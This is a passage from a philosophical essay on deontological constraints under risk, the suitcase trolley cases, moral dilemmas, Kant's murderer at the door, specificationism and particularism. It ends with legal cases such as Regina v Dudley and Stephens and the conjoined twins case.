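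Smith avoids this by using two separate dimensions of value, an idea he takes from the philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach. Suppose we write a death as ⟨−1, 0⟩ and a headache as ⟨0, −1⟩. We compare options by their first numbers and use the second only to break ties. No number of headaches can then outweigh a death, but a smaller chance of death is still better than a larger one.

| Option | Chance of death | If a death is infinitely bad | With two dimensions |
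|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 | −∞ | ⟨−1, 0⟩ |
| First medicine | 0.2 | −∞ | ⟨−0.2, 0⟩ |
| Second medicine | 0.01 | −∞ | ⟨−0.01, 0⟩ |
| Third medicine | 0.00000001 | −∞ | ⟨−0.00000001, 0⟩ |

This solves the doctor's problem but leaves the ranking far too strict. Suppose your friend has a headache and you could drive to the pharmacy for painkillers, with a 0.00000001 chance of killing someone on the way. The drive scores ⟨−0.00000001, 0⟩ and staying at home scores ⟨0, −1⟩. Staying at home wins on the first number, and would still win if a million people had headaches, so the priority of life again amounts to the no-risk rule.

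In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach describes a less strict alternative, in which the benefits competing with a constraint have a limited total value. For instance, we could count a death as 1,000,000, the first headache as ½, the second as ¼, the third as ⅛ and so on. The headaches never add up to more than 1, so they can't outweigh a death. But the risk on the drive counts as only 0.01, so you may take it to relieve a single headache. Ordinary expected utility then works without infinities. The drawback is that the hundredth person's headache counts for almost nothing, only because ninety-nine other people have headaches too.

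Lee-Stronach thinks both proposals look less arbitrary if we stop assuming that each good or bad feature of an act contributes the same value whatever the other features are. Suppose a society could secure its future happiness by torturing an innocent child. On his view, that happiness would have little or no moral value, because its value depends on not committing such a wrong. There would therefore be no large benefit for the wrong to outweigh. He calls this kind of priority "preconditionality", which is one way of stating the idea that the principle comes before benefits.

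This account is plausible when the agent knows that the act is wrong, but its implications for risk are less clear. If good deeds lose their value only when they actually wrong someone, then an unlucky driver and a lucky one did things of different value, although neither could have known how things would turn out. If a risk of wronging someone is enough to remove the value, we need to know how great the risk has to be.

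### Ignoring small risks

Lee-Stronach proposed ignoring risks that are small enough, and Smith develops this proposal. If we ignore any outcome with a probability below 0.00000002, the drive to the pharmacy scores ⟨0, 0⟩ and is better than letting your friend suffer.

But whether a risk is small enough to ignore depends on how we describe it. In a case adapted from Smith's, a pile contains 100 million identical-looking pills. Ten are poisonous and the rest are painkillers, and you are thinking of giving your friend one at random. The chance of choosing a poisonous pill is 0.0000001, which is too high to ignore. But the chance of choosing any *particular* poisonous pill is 0.00000001, which is low enough to ignore. If we treat each poisonous pill as a separate outcome, we can therefore ignore them all. If we also treat each painkiller as a separate outcome, we can ignore every possible result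 of giving your friend a pill.

Lee-Stronach suggests comparing each outcome's probability with that of the likeliest outcome, so that at least one outcome always remains under consideration. Smith replies that the verdict can still change when we divide the outcomes more finely.

Smith's own solution is to decide which risks to ignore by how *abnormal* an outcome would be, meaning how much explanation it would need, rather than how improbable it is. If a sober driver in a working car kills someone on a short trip, there must be an explanation, such as the brakes failing or someone running into the road. If a pill drawn at random is poisonous, no explanation is needed. So you may ignore the risk of the drive, but not the risk of the pill, even if only one pill in a billion is poisonous.

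The two kinds of risk also combine differently. The probability that one of two incompatible things will happen is the sum of their probabilities, but the abnormality of one or the other happening is that of the less abnormal of the two, because explaining either is enough. So if an outcome isn't abnormal, dividing it into smaller parts can't make every part abnormal. Suppose you spend an hour without a mask among people with a contagious disease, and have an 80% chance of catching it. You are very unlikely to catch it in any one second, but catching it then would not be abnormal, so you can't dismiss the danger by considering each second separately.

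Smith admits that his view can allow people to ignore a highly probable outcome, and he leaves this problem for later work. The problem is serious in the trials, where a hundred defendants are each convicted on the word of a witness who seems reliable. If one of them is innocent, that needs explaining, since the witness must have lied or made a mistake. If this is abnormal enough for the court to ignore in each case, then the court may also ignore the possibility that at least one of the hundred is innocent, which is no less abnormal but has a probability of 98.3%. An absolutist who wants to keep the courts open might welcome this result, but it is odd to call something negligible when it is almost certain to happen.

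### Where a risk threshold could come from

A risk threshold seems as arbitrary as a threshold for the number of lives. Tarsney tries to derive a risk threshold from a principle of rational choice called stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The $2 ticket dominates because both give you a 50% chance of at least $1, but only the $2 ticket gives you any chance of $2. There seems to be no reason to choose the $1 ticket.

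Tarsney applies this to a man who has a ticket for a football game but vaguely remembers promising to help his friend Petunia paint her house that afternoon. If he did promise, keeping the promise has infinite value and breaking it has infinite disvalue. If he didn't, the game is worth 20 to him and painting is worth 5. Let *p* be the probability that he promised. Painting has probability *p* of being worth at least 20, and the game has probability 1 − *p*. When *p* is at least 0.5, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, so painting dominates. When *p* is lower, he may go to the game. If there is also a one-in-three chance that his team will lose and the game will be worth −10, the threshold falls to 0.4.

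This gives a threshold without stipulating one or multiplying infinity by anything. But 0.5 is very permissive for serious constraints. A judge could disregard a 49% chance that the defendant was innocent. Tarsney replies that dominance sets only a minimum standard, to which deontologists can add stricter principles. That is fair, but the stricter principles would then largely determine how much risk is acceptable. The argument also depends on assigning infinite value to keeping the promise as well as infinite disvalue to breaking it. It is strange to say that a judge achieves something infinitely good whenever she doesn't punish an innocent person. If acquitting an innocent defendant has no special value, convicting has some chance of a better result than any acquittal could bring, so acquitting dominates only if she is certain he is innocent.

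Tarsney proposes applying the threshold only to single choices, to avoid the problem of combining acts. If two skiers are each just likely enough to be guilty, you may shoot both. Jackson and Smith asked what happens if you could kill both with one bullet. Tarsney says you would still be making two choices, because you could have shot only one. But if the *only* way to stop either skier is to shoot both with one bullet, there is just one choice, and the combined risk makes it impermissible. You may therefore shoot both skiers together only if you could also have shot them separately, a result Tarsney accepts is very counterintuitive.

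Tarsney thinks every absolutist has to accept something like this, because of the following series of steps:

1. A person may run a 1% risk of killing someone innocent to save ten others.
2. If so, a thousand people may each do this independently, with different potential victims, although at least one innocent person will almost certainly die.
3. If so, one person may do it a thousand times in her life.
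4. If so, she may do all of it at once. She might be an alien with a thousand fingers, who presses a thousand buttons together.
5. If so, she may press a master button that has the same effect.
6. If so, she may press the master button even if there are no separate buttons, so that she makes only one choice.
7. If so, she may press it even if the risks are linked in such a way that exactly ten innocent people will die.
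8. If so, she may press it even if she knows their names.

It follows that she may kill ten identifiable innocent people to save 10,000, which an absolutist must deny. Tarsney thinks step 6 is the least implausible step to reject. Someone who follows Anscombe might prefer to reject step 7, because the agent first knows for certain there that she will kill innocent people. But the probability that an innocent person will die is already about 99.996% by step 2, so this reason for rejecting step 7 makes a very small difference in probability matter a great deal.

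People who think constraints can be outweighed don't face this problem. Huemer suggests that if a breach that is sure to happen has weight *W*, a probability *p* of a breach has weight *p* × *W*. Suppose one killing is justified only if it saves at least 1,000 lives. A 1% risk of killing someone must then save at least ten lives, so a thousand such risks must save 10,000, the same as ten certain killings. The number of buttons makes no difference. This is a strong argument for weighing, though accepting it means giving up the idea that the surgeon can ignore benefits below the threshold.

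Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, denies that deontologists have to measure the wrongness of a risky act by multiplying a probability by a value. In one of his examples, a driver could take a short cut across farmland where children too small to be seen from his truck often play. This is clearly wrong if he is only selling wheat. It may be required at harvest time, when the farm strictly forbids the children to play there and the truck carries food for people in a famine. Tenenbaum accepts that a higher risk to the children can never make the drive easier to justify, but doesn't think this shows that its wrongness is a probability multiplied by a value. He argues that constraints apply to intentional acts, and that risk changes which act a person performs. On this view, driving blindly through a field of children is a different kind of wrong from killing, rather than a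 killing discounted by its probability. This seems true to how people think about recklessness. However, the driver still has to know when crossing a field becomes reckless, which is hard to judge without considering how likely he is to hit a child.

### People in suitcases

The judge is uncertain whether the defendant is innocent. Sometimes we know that everyone is innocent but not which of them our act will harm. Kowalczyk examines such a case in *Persons, Populations, and Value* (2020), and it also appears in the article *People in Suitcases* (2023).

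Three people, Aye, Bea and Cee, are inside identical suitcases. Two of the suitcases are in the path of a runaway trolley, and the third is on a footbridge above the track. Nobody knows who is where. You can pull a lever that topples the suitcase off the footbridge, which will kill the person inside but stop the trolley.

Each person has a 2/3 chance of dying if you do nothing and a 1/3 chance if you topple the suitcase. All three would want you to topple it if they cared only about surviving. But you would be using one person's body to save two others, as in Footbridge.

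Some people who accept constraints think you should push. Kowalczyk calls their view ex-ante deontology. On this view, the constraint applies unless an act improves everyone's prospects, given what is known at the time. Nozick's complaint about uncompensated sacrifice doesn't seem to apply, because everyone gets a better chance of living. The view also fits Kleingeld's point that we may sometimes presume consent. It faces a problem when you will learn who is in which suitcase before you have finished.

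### The problem for those who push

Suppose the lever is rusty, so you have to start pushing at noon and keep going until the trolley arrives at 1:15. By 1:00 everyone will have looked out of their suitcases. At noon, pushing is in everyone's interest, so you start. At 1:00 you see that Aye is on the footbridge. Pushing is no longer in her interest, so the constraint applies again and you stop. Bea and Cee die, and Aye is mildly traumatised by seeing you try to kill her. If you had walked away at noon, Bea and Cee would still have died, but Aye would have been spared the trauma.

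You might avoid this by predicting at noon that you will stop, and therefore not starting. But suppose the lever now works easily, and you can push it either at noon or at 1:00. Pushing at noon would mildly traumatise the two survivors, who would have to listen to the dying person's screams for an hour. You know that if you wait, you will see who is on the footbridge and refuse to push. So you push at noon, and traumatise two people to avoid learning who is on the footbridge. By the same reasoning, if you already knew who was where, it might be right to take a pill that made you forget.

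The remaining option is to make a plan at noon and stick to it, even after you see Aye's face. Judith Jarvis Thomson once defended a view like this. The view gives sensible results in both cases, but it makes the right act depend on what people knew in the past. Suppose a prophet told you in 1990 that you would one day find Aye, Bea and Cee on a footbridge and a track. Whether you may push Aye now would depend on whether the prophet also told you who would be where.

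Kowalczyk turns this into a general argument against constraints. A coin toss will decide whether you can harm Bea to give Aye a larger benefit, or harm Aye to give Bea a larger benefit. Before the toss, a plan to do the harm however the coin lands improves both their prospects. If you should act in everyone's interest, you should adopt this plan, and if you should be consistent, you should carry it out when the coin lands. If past ignorance is also irrelevant, you should harm Bea to benefit Aye even when there was never any coin, which a constraint forbids.

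The blogger Bentham's Bulldog defends Kowalczyk's argument in a May 2026 post, *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, and adds further objections. Some concern how much you have to know about a person before the constraint applies. In an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare, a red ear sticks out of a crack in the suitcase on the footbridge. It is hard to believe that seeing a little more of the head would make pushing wrong. In another case, there are no suitcases and you know the names of the people involved, but you run onto the bridge with your eyes closed and push whoever is there. If it is wrong to push the person with your eyes open, closing them shouldn't make it permissible.

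These objections seem decisive against the compromise, but they are much weaker against someone who thinks you should leave the lever alone from the beginning.

### The problem for those who refuse

An obvious objection to refusing is that everyone involved would want you to push. Bentham's Bulldog also describes a case of Hare's that makes the refusal look inconsistent. A second track runs beside the first, with its own trolley and footbridge, and three suitcases full of sand in matching positions. Each person has a button. Aye's button swaps her suitcase with the matching suitcase of sand, then topples whatever is on the second footbridge. If Aye was on the first track, she survives because the falling suitcase stops the second trolley. If she was on the first footbridge, she falls and dies. The button therefore reduces her risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3 and affects nobody else.

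It seems clear that you should press it, and the same is true of Bea's button and Cee's. But once you have pressed all three, everyone is on the second track or its footbridge, and one person falls and saves the other two, exactly as if you had pushed the lever. Someone who refuses to push the lever must either leave one of the buttons unpressed, although pressing it would help one person without making anyone else worse off, or say that three acts can each be permissible but forbidden in combination.

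A believer in constraints could press all three buttons and still refuse to pull the lever. Each button puts one person at risk for that person's own sake, as a surgeon does with a risky operation, whereas the lever uses whoever is on the footbridge for the sake of the others. This distinction fits the principle about means quite well, but it makes the right choice depend on whether the controls have one switch or three, as in the case of the single bullet.

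The post also compares the suitcases with a doctor who has ten patients in comas. Nine have a fatal disease, but the doctor can't tell which. A medicine will cure those nine but kill the healthy one. The doctor should surely give it to all ten, and the author finds it hard to say how this differs from pushing the lever. But the principle does distinguish the two cases, because the healthy patient's death doesn't help to cure the others, whereas the trolley stops only because it hits somebody.

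The last of the cases that the post takes from Kowalczyk involves no uncertainty. Aye is on the footbridge first, then Bea, then Cee, and finally Aye again, while the other two are always on the track. At each stage except the final one, you can push the person on the footbridge, or leave, which stops the shuffling and lets the other two die. If you leave at the very start, Aye is also mildly traumatised. The argument compares the options in pairs:

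- Pushing Cee is better than waiting until the end, because Cee dies either way and Bea is saved.
- Leaving while Cee is on the footbridge is better than pushing her, because of the constraint.
- Pushing Bea is better than that, because Bea dies either way and Aye is saved.
- Leaving while Bea is on the footbridge is better than pushing her, again because of the constraint.
- Pushing Aye at the start is better than that, because Aye dies either way and Cee is saved.
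- Leaving at the start is better than pushing Aye.
- Waiting until the end is better than leaving at the start, because the same two people die and Aye avoids the trauma.

The comparisons form a cycle, so every option is worse than some other. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that deontologists have no plausible reply.

They do have one if the constraint determines which acts may be considered at all. An absolutist like Anscombe would exclude every push without ranking it against the alternatives, reject leaving at the start because it traumatises Aye for nothing, and choose among the remaining options. This avoids the circle, but she has to deny that we should always prefer an outcome that is better for someone and worse for nobody. If she waits until the end, Bea and Cee both die, whereas pushing Cee would have saved Bea and left Cee no worse off.

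## Conflicting duties and cases the principle leaves open

A constraint forbids some acts but often leaves several others to choose from, and the principle may give no reason to prefer one of them. If the person choosing has other duties, such as a duty to help people in danger, there may be no remaining act that fulfils them all.

### Choosing whom to help

Suppose a doctor has the drug from Taurek's example, which can save either one patient or five. Whatever she does with it, she harms nobody as a means. The principle therefore permits her to treat the one, treat the five or toss a coin. It also permits her to treat whoever is richest, or to treat nobody.

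Anscombe discussed this kind of case in a short 1967 reply to Foot and accepted part of this result. She thought the doctor could give the whole dose to the one patient without wronging the other five, provided the doctor didn't do it out of contempt for them.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Kant thought people act rightly only if they treat everyone as an end, in addition to not using anyone merely as a means. Expressing contempt for someone can therefore be wrong even if you aren't using them. By this standard, the doctor who goes home acts wrongly, but all six patients are ends in themselves, so the standard doesn't tell her how to divide the drug.

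Some deontologists would save the five, while others would toss a coin or hold a lottery that gives the larger group a better chance. All of them can accept the principle about means.

One way to settle the cases the principle leaves open is to choose the option with the best results whenever no constraint or special permission applies. The doctor would then treat the five patients. But a hospital would also allocate most of its budget this way, and a rescue team would use the same test to choose which of two flooded villages to reach first, so the principle would govern only a small part of ethics. The alternative is to add more duties, which can conflict.

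### How two duties can lead to a contradiction

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* counts a conflict of duties as a moral dilemma only if neither duty overrides the other. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates asks whether you should return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has gone out of his mind. You shouldn't, because preventing harm matters more than returning property on time, so this conflict is not a dilemma. A better candidate is an example from the American philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus, described in Greenspan (1983), in which a doctor can save either of two patients who need him equally, but not both.

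Let A be saving the first patient and B saving the second. The case leads to a contradiction if we accept two principles that most people find obvious.

1. The doctor ought to do A.
2. The doctor ought to do B.
3. The doctor cannot do both A and B.
4. If he ought to do A and ought to do B, then he ought to do both. (This is the agglomeration principle.)
5. If he ought to do something, then he can do it. ("Ought" implies "can".)
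6. So he ought to do both A and B. (From 1, 2 and 4.)
7. So he can do both A and B. (From 5 and 6.)

Step 7 contradicts step 3, which is just a fact about the situation, so at least one of steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 must be false.

Kant and Ross deny that the first two are both true. Kant called a conflict of duties "inconceivable". Timmermann (2013) explains in *Kantian Dilemmas?* that Kant thought only *grounds* of obligation can conflict. A ground is a sound but inconclusive argument for having a duty, and the stronger ground determines what the duty is. Timmermann adds that it is hard to say in theory what makes one ground stronger than another. Ross's pro tanto duties work in much the same way, since only one of them can be what a person ought to do all things considered. Both philosophers can therefore keep agglomeration and "ought implies can".

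Bernard Williams thought that both duties could be real, and in 1965 he rejected agglomeration, the principle that if you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both. On his view, the doctor ought to save each patient, but it is not true that he ought to save both. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, thinks Williams went too far by rejecting the principle in every case. If you ought to post a letter and ought to collect your child from school, it is useful to conclude that you ought to do both. Beirlaen would keep agglomeration but make its use depend on "ought implies can".

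Others, including the British philosopher E. J. Lemmon, gave up "ought implies can" instead. *Can Kant tell us what to do?* (2023) takes a similar position for Kantians, arguing that genuine duties remain binding even when we cannot fulfil them.

Marcus also accepted that dilemmas are real, so she could not keep both agglomeration and "ought implies can" as truths about every case. She mainly wanted to show that a moral code can be consistent even if it produces dilemmas. She called a set of rules consistent if people can obey all of them in some possible world. The doctor's rules pass this test, because in a world with more doctors he would not have to choose. As the encyclopedia says, this is little comfort to someone who faces the choice in our world. But Marcus drew the practical lesson that we should arrange our lives and institutions so that our duties conflict as rarely as possible.

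Dilemmas can lead to a contradiction even if we reject agglomeration. Suppose that when you ought to do something, you also ought to do whatever necessarily goes with it. The doctor can't save the first patient if he saves the second, so if he ought to save the second, he ought not to save the first. But he also ought to save the first, so the same act is both required and forbidden. According to the encyclopedia, this argument is stronger than the one about agglomeration. Defenders of dilemmas usually reject the assumption that duties extend to whatever necessarily goes with them. You can bandage a wounded traveller only if he is wounded, but it doesn't follow that he ought to be wounded.

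Williams and Marcus also appealed to how people feel afterwards. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who could join the Free French or stay with his mother, who depended on him. It would be appropriate for him to feel guilty whichever he chose. If guilt is appropriate only after wrongdoing, he would have done wrong either way.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because regret can be just as painful as guilt. The encyclopedia describes an army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic. She will deeply regret the pain she causes, but she has done nothing wrong. Anyone who insists that the student should feel guilt rather than regret assumes that he faces a dilemma. People may even feel guilt when nobody could blame them. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a careful driver kills a boy whose sled slides under his car, and we would find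 it strange if the driver calmly said that he had nothing to feel guilty about.

Conflicts within a single rule are harder to explain away, because a rule cannot override itself. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a concentration camp guard tells Sophie to choose which of her two children he will kill. If she refuses, he will kill both. People who deny that there are moral dilemmas say she has only one duty, to save one child or the other. This is clearly right for someone who can pull only one of two drowning strangers from the water, but it is harder to accept for Sophie, who has to choose one of her children to be killed. Everything she can do may be forbidden, which is different from having two duties to help and time for only one.

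Thomas Nagel gave a more general reason to expect dilemmas. According to *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas*, he argued that values have different sources which we cannot always compare, so some conflicts may have no resolution. But this may mean only that we are permitted to choose either option, as with Finnis's incommensurable goods.

### The murderer at the door

In 1797 the French writer Benjamin Constant criticised a "German philosopher" who supposedly thought it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asked whether our friend was hiding in our house. Kant replied the same year, defending exactly this view in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*.

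Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant’s ‘murderer at the door’*, corrects several common beliefs about the case. Augustine had discussed it before Kant, and by 1797 it was as familiar to philosophers as trolley cases are now. Neither Kant nor Constant mentions a door. In most versions the pursuer comes openly with a drawn sword, and the householder can't stay silent because the pursuer would then kill him too.

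The principle against harming innocent people doesn't forbid this lie, because the murderer is not innocent. The conflict arises only for someone who also accepts a strict duty to be truthful, as Kant did. That duty requires the householder to answer honestly, while the duty to help people in danger seems to require him to lie.

Kant avoided the contradiction by denying that anyone could have a duty to lie. He thought we owe truthfulness to everyone, because a liar does what he can to make all statements untrustworthy, and contracts depend on trust. The lie therefore wrongs mankind in general, even if it does not wrong the murderer. If the householder tells the truth and the friend dies, Kant regarded the death as an accident, because the householder was not free to answer in any other way. But he held a liar responsible for whatever follows. Suppose the householder says his friend has gone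 out, and the friend really has slipped out unnoticed. If the murderer leaves, meets the friend in the street and kills him, Kant thought a court could hold the householder responsible for the death.

This is a poor argument. One lie to a murderer does hardly any damage to contracts. Timmermann calls the reasoning "woefully inadequate" and traces it to the theologian Johann David Michaelis, who had used it in 1750. The friend's death is also not an accident in any ordinary sense, since the householder knows what the murderer will do with the answer. A defender of double effect could call the death a foreseen side effect of telling the truth, but would still need a proportionately grave reason for permitting it.

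Varden (2010) tries to make Kant's position less shocking by reading the essay as a discussion of law. On her account, Kant was asking how a court in a just state should treat the householder, not what a good person would do. A court may not punish him for answering truthfully under threat, because the murderer alone committed the crime. If he lied, he would become part of what happened and share responsibility for its consequences. Varden adds that the Nazis did not represent a public authority in Kant's sense, so people who hid Jews had no duty to be truthful to them.

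Timmermann agrees that the essay belongs to the philosophy of law. This reading explains why Kant says so much about courts and contracts, but it leaves open what the householder should do. Timmermann also points out that by the 1790s Kant believed people owe themselves a separate, ethical duty of truthfulness, which was also absolute.

Korsgaard's *The Right to Lie* (1986) offers the most ambitious Kantian solution. She applies two versions of the categorical imperative and gets different answers. The Formula of Universal Law requires us to act only on principles that we could will everyone to follow. Korsgaard takes this to mean that a method must still work if everyone uses it. False promises fail this test, because nobody would lend money if everyone who wanted a loan lied about repaying it. But she imagines a murderer who hides his purpose and thinks the householder suspects nothing.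 He would expect an honest answer even if everyone lied to murderers, so the lie would still work and would pass the test.

The Formula of Humanity is stricter. Korsgaard reads it as requiring that other people have a chance to choose, and on that reading it forbids every lie, including lies to murderers.

To reconcile Kant's Formula of Humanity with his Formula of Universal Law, Korsgaard borrows John Rawls's distinction between principles for a just society and principles for dealing with injustice. In ordinary life we should live up to the Formula of Humanity. When doing so would make us tools of evil, it becomes a goal to work towards, and we may depart from it as long as we never violate the Formula of Universal Law. She thinks the householder should lie, both to help his friend and because self-respect forbids him to let a murderer exploit his honesty. If he tells the truth, he shows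 bad character, but he is not an accomplice to the murder.

This solution faces several objections. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* argues that the Formula of Universal Law forbids lying too. Korsgaard herself imagines a philanthropist who pretends to conduct a survey in order to find suitable people to give money to. If you see through him, her argument permits you to lie to get the money. She accepts this, but says you have no good moral reason to do it.

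Timmermann asks why we should be free to lie to a deceitful murderer but not to an honest one with a sword in his hand. Korsgaard answers that anyone whom a murderer forces to reply may lie in self-defence. Kant said something similar in his lectures in the 1770s but no longer believed it by 1797. Korsgaard's answer seems the best one for a Kantian to give. But if self-defence justifies the lie, it no longer matters whether the lie would work as a universal practice.

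A more serious worry is what Korsgaard's theory would permit besides lying. She suggests that great natural evils, as well as human wickedness, can justify departing from the Formula of Humanity. If five patients dying of organ failure are such an evil, only the Formula of Universal Law protects the healthy patient from the surgeon. But a transplanted kidney would work just as well if every surgeon killed to get one. The formula might still forbid the killing, because patients would stay away from hospitals if they knew about the practice, but this has very little to do with why killing him is wrong.

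### Constraints that everyone can always obey

Absolutists can prevent many conflicts by making constraints purely negative, because a person can refrain from killing, torturing and lying all at once. Even the householder can do this by staying silent, though he may be killed for it. Duties to help people would then give way whenever someone could fulfil them only by breaching a constraint.

Negative constraints also avoid conflicts between different people's duties, since everyone can refrain from killing at the same time. Duties to help can conflict, as in a case of Alexander Dietz's that the encyclopedia describes. A small group ought to save two strangers and can do so only if every member takes part, but one member ought to be saving her own child instead.

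This remedy doesn't help Foot's tram driver, who will kill somebody whichever way he steers. To deal with such cases, some deontologists limit what counts as killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several of these limits, including an exception for redirecting a threat and the view that enabling somebody else to kill isn't killing in the relevant sense. On the second view, you may drive terrorists to a place where they can murder a policeman if they will otherwise murder your family, although you may not shoot the policeman yourself. You may also choose which of several villagers a tyrant will execute. Sophie likewise kills nobody, because the guard does the killing.

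This seems right about Sophie, but the policeman's widow would surely have a complaint against the driver. Limits of this kind also encourage what the legal scholar Leo Katz calls "avoision", keeping to the letter of a rule while evading its purpose. People might look for ways to get others to kill their victims, or replace a forbidden aim with a respectable one.

Widening the constraint creates the opposite problem. Suppose we breach it whenever our choice makes the difference between life and death. A rescuer who leaves one person to drown so that she can save two others then breaches it, but she would also breach it by saving the one and leaving the two. Such conflicts are common under a wide constraint. Narrowing it makes them rare but leaves more cases like the doctor's, in which the principle gives no answer.

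### Writing exceptions into the rule

Constant responded to the case of the murderer by proposing that we have a duty to tell the truth only to people who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that harms others. This is an early example of specificationism, the view that rules such as "do not lie" and "do not kill the innocent" are abbreviations of complete rules, which include all their exceptions and so never conflict with one another.

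Kant replied that exceptions destroy the universality that makes something a principle. He thought that anyone who wants to consider exceptions before promising to tell the truth is already a potential liar. His argument about universality is unconvincing, because a rule with exceptions, such as "do not lie except to someone who is threatening a life", can still apply to everyone, just as "do not lie" does.

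Getting the exceptions right is harder. Constant's version permits far too much, since it would let a witness lie because honest evidence may harm a thief. We could add that the harm must be unjust, but then we need to know which harms are unjust before we can apply the rule. Critics say specificationists always work this way, by deciding what to do in a case and then adding an exception to match. If so, the complete rule cannot guide anyone in a new case.

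Specificationists reply that we need finely divided rules anyway. Heidi Hurd and Michael Moore argue that punishment should be proportional to the wrong, so we have to distinguish wrongs as finely as we distinguish the punishments they deserve. This is a good reason to think moral rules are more complicated than slogans, but it doesn't show that anyone could write the exceptions down before the cases arise.

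Specificationism also has trouble explaining what people owe each other after a conflict. In Anscombe's example, you grab a neighbour's rug to smother flames. If the complete rule against taking property has an exception for fires, you didn't break it. Yet most people think you should replace the rug. Ross could say that the neighbour still had a claim, but something more urgent outweighed it. A specificationist has to add a separate duty to replace things taken in emergencies.

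A defender of the principle about means must also decide which exceptions to allow. If the rule can include the exception "unless it would save a thousand lives", specificationism is threshold deontology in different words. If only other duties can create exceptions, the rule does not depend on results, but it may still require Janik to let millions die.

### Dilemmas that people bring on themselves

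The American philosopher Alan Donagan combined absolute rules with unstated conditions that keep them from conflicting. He thought true dilemmas arise only when someone has already done wrong, a view similar to Thomas Aquinas's. If you promise the same horse to two people, for example, you will break a promise whatever you do next. Donagan did not think this revealed a defect in morality, because someone who had followed its rules from the start would never have been in this position.

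The view is attractive because it blames the person at fault. It also fits Kamm's case of the repentant bomber, who has a strong duty to undo what he did but, because of his crime, has no innocent way to do it.

But neither Marcus's doctor nor Sophie has done anything wrong. Donagan would have to say that neither is in a true dilemma, because each has a duty to save one person or the other. That is plausible for the doctor, and defensible for Sophie if the guard alone is the killer.

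Thomas Hill, another Kantian, doubts that a moral theory can leave a dilemma unresolved even when the person is at fault for it. In his view, morality requires imperfect and often guilty people to act rightly "from that point on". This seems correct, since most people have done something wrong and a theory that guided only the innocent would be of little use. The person who promised the horse twice still has to decide who gets it, and being told "you should not have promised" doesn't help. The answer might depend on who needs the horse more or who was promised it first, and Donagan's rules would have to cover this as well.

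### Judgement without rules

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy thought the search for better rules was a mistake. Ross had left only the weighing of duties to judgement, and believed that each kind of duty always counts in the same direction. Dancy denied this. His view, particularism, is that a feature which counts against one act may count for nothing in another case, or even in favour. In an example from *Moral Reasons* (1993), you borrow a book from someone and then discover that he stole it from a library. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to him, but Dancy thinks it is no reason at all in this case.

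A particularist can easily deal with the case of the murderer at the door. The fact that an answer would be a lie is usually a reason against giving it, but perhaps it is no reason when the listener wants the truth so that he can kill someone. The householder just has to see what matters in his situation. He faces no conflict of duties, and no rule needs an exception.

The example of the book is less decisive than it looks. Someone who believes in rules can reply that the reason to return the book is the owner's right to it, not the borrowing, and that this right always counts in favor of returning it. They can defend the principle about means in a similar way. An act that harms someone may not be wrong, because the person might be an attacker or might have consented. But it is hard to think of a case in which using an innocent, unwilling victim for other people's benefit counts for nothing,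 and it counts against what Janik did too.

Dancy could accept that some features matter almost everywhere, because he allowed that certain considerations are reasons by default and count unless something special prevents it. But he denied that we can conclude an act is wrong from the fact that it harms an innocent person as a means, without looking at the rest of the case.

Brad Hooker, a rule consequentialist, objected that it would be difficult to trust a particularist. If you make an agreement with someone who thinks a promise might give him no reason at all to keep it, you can't predict what he will do when keeping it becomes inconvenient. The objection is stronger for killing than for promises. A patient who goes into hospital for a minor operation wants to be sure that the surgeon will treat his innocence and unwillingness as reasons not to kill him, rather than decide case by case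 whether they matter.

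## Killing, torture and dirty hands in law and public office

Judges have to decide hard cases that philosophers can leave unresolved. They have ruled on several cases in which people killed or threatened someone to save others, and their reasons often resemble philosophers' arguments about whether the end can justify the means. However, they were deciding what the law permits, which may differ from what is right.

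### Killing one person to save others

In July 1884 the English yacht *Mignonette* sank, leaving four people in an open boat. According to a summary of the case, *Regina v Dudley and Stephens*, their only provisions were two tins of turnips. On the twentieth day two of the men, Thomas Dudley and Edwin Stephens, killed the ship's boy, Richard Parker, who was about 17 and the weakest of the four. The third man took no part in the killing but joined them in eating the body. A passing ship picked them up four days later.

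In *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, the jury found that the men would probably have died if they had not eaten Parker, and that he would probably have died before them. The England and Wales High Court still held that killing him was murder. Lord Coleridge, who gave the judgment, denied that people have an absolute duty to preserve their own lives, since a soldier or a ship's captain may have a duty to die. He asked who could judge whether such a killing was necessary, and how anyone could compare the value of two lives. He objected that this defence would leave the decision to those who stood to gain from it. Another judge added that if no ship had come, the same reasoning would have allowed two of the survivors to kill the third, and then the stronger of those two to kill the other.

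Coleridge accepted that a judge might have given in to the same temptation. "We are often compelled to set up standards we cannot reach ourselves," he said. He left mercy to the Crown, which commuted the death sentences to six months in prison.

In *R v Howe* (1987) the House of Lords likewise refused to accept a threat of death as a defence to murder. Lord Hailsham said that a man who kills an innocent person under such a threat is embracing the "morally disreputable principle that the end justifies the means", rather than choosing the lesser evil. The Court of Appeal quoted this remark in *In re A (Children)* (2000), but permitted an operation that was certain to kill a baby.

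The court called the baby Mary and her conjoined twin Jodie. Mary's heart and lungs could not keep her alive, so she depended on blood that Jodie's heart pumped through a shared artery. If the twins stayed joined, Jodie's heart would fail and both would die, probably within three to six months. If surgeons cut the artery, Mary would die within minutes, but Jodie could expect a fairly normal life. Their parents, devout Roman Catholics, could not consent to killing one daughter to save the other.

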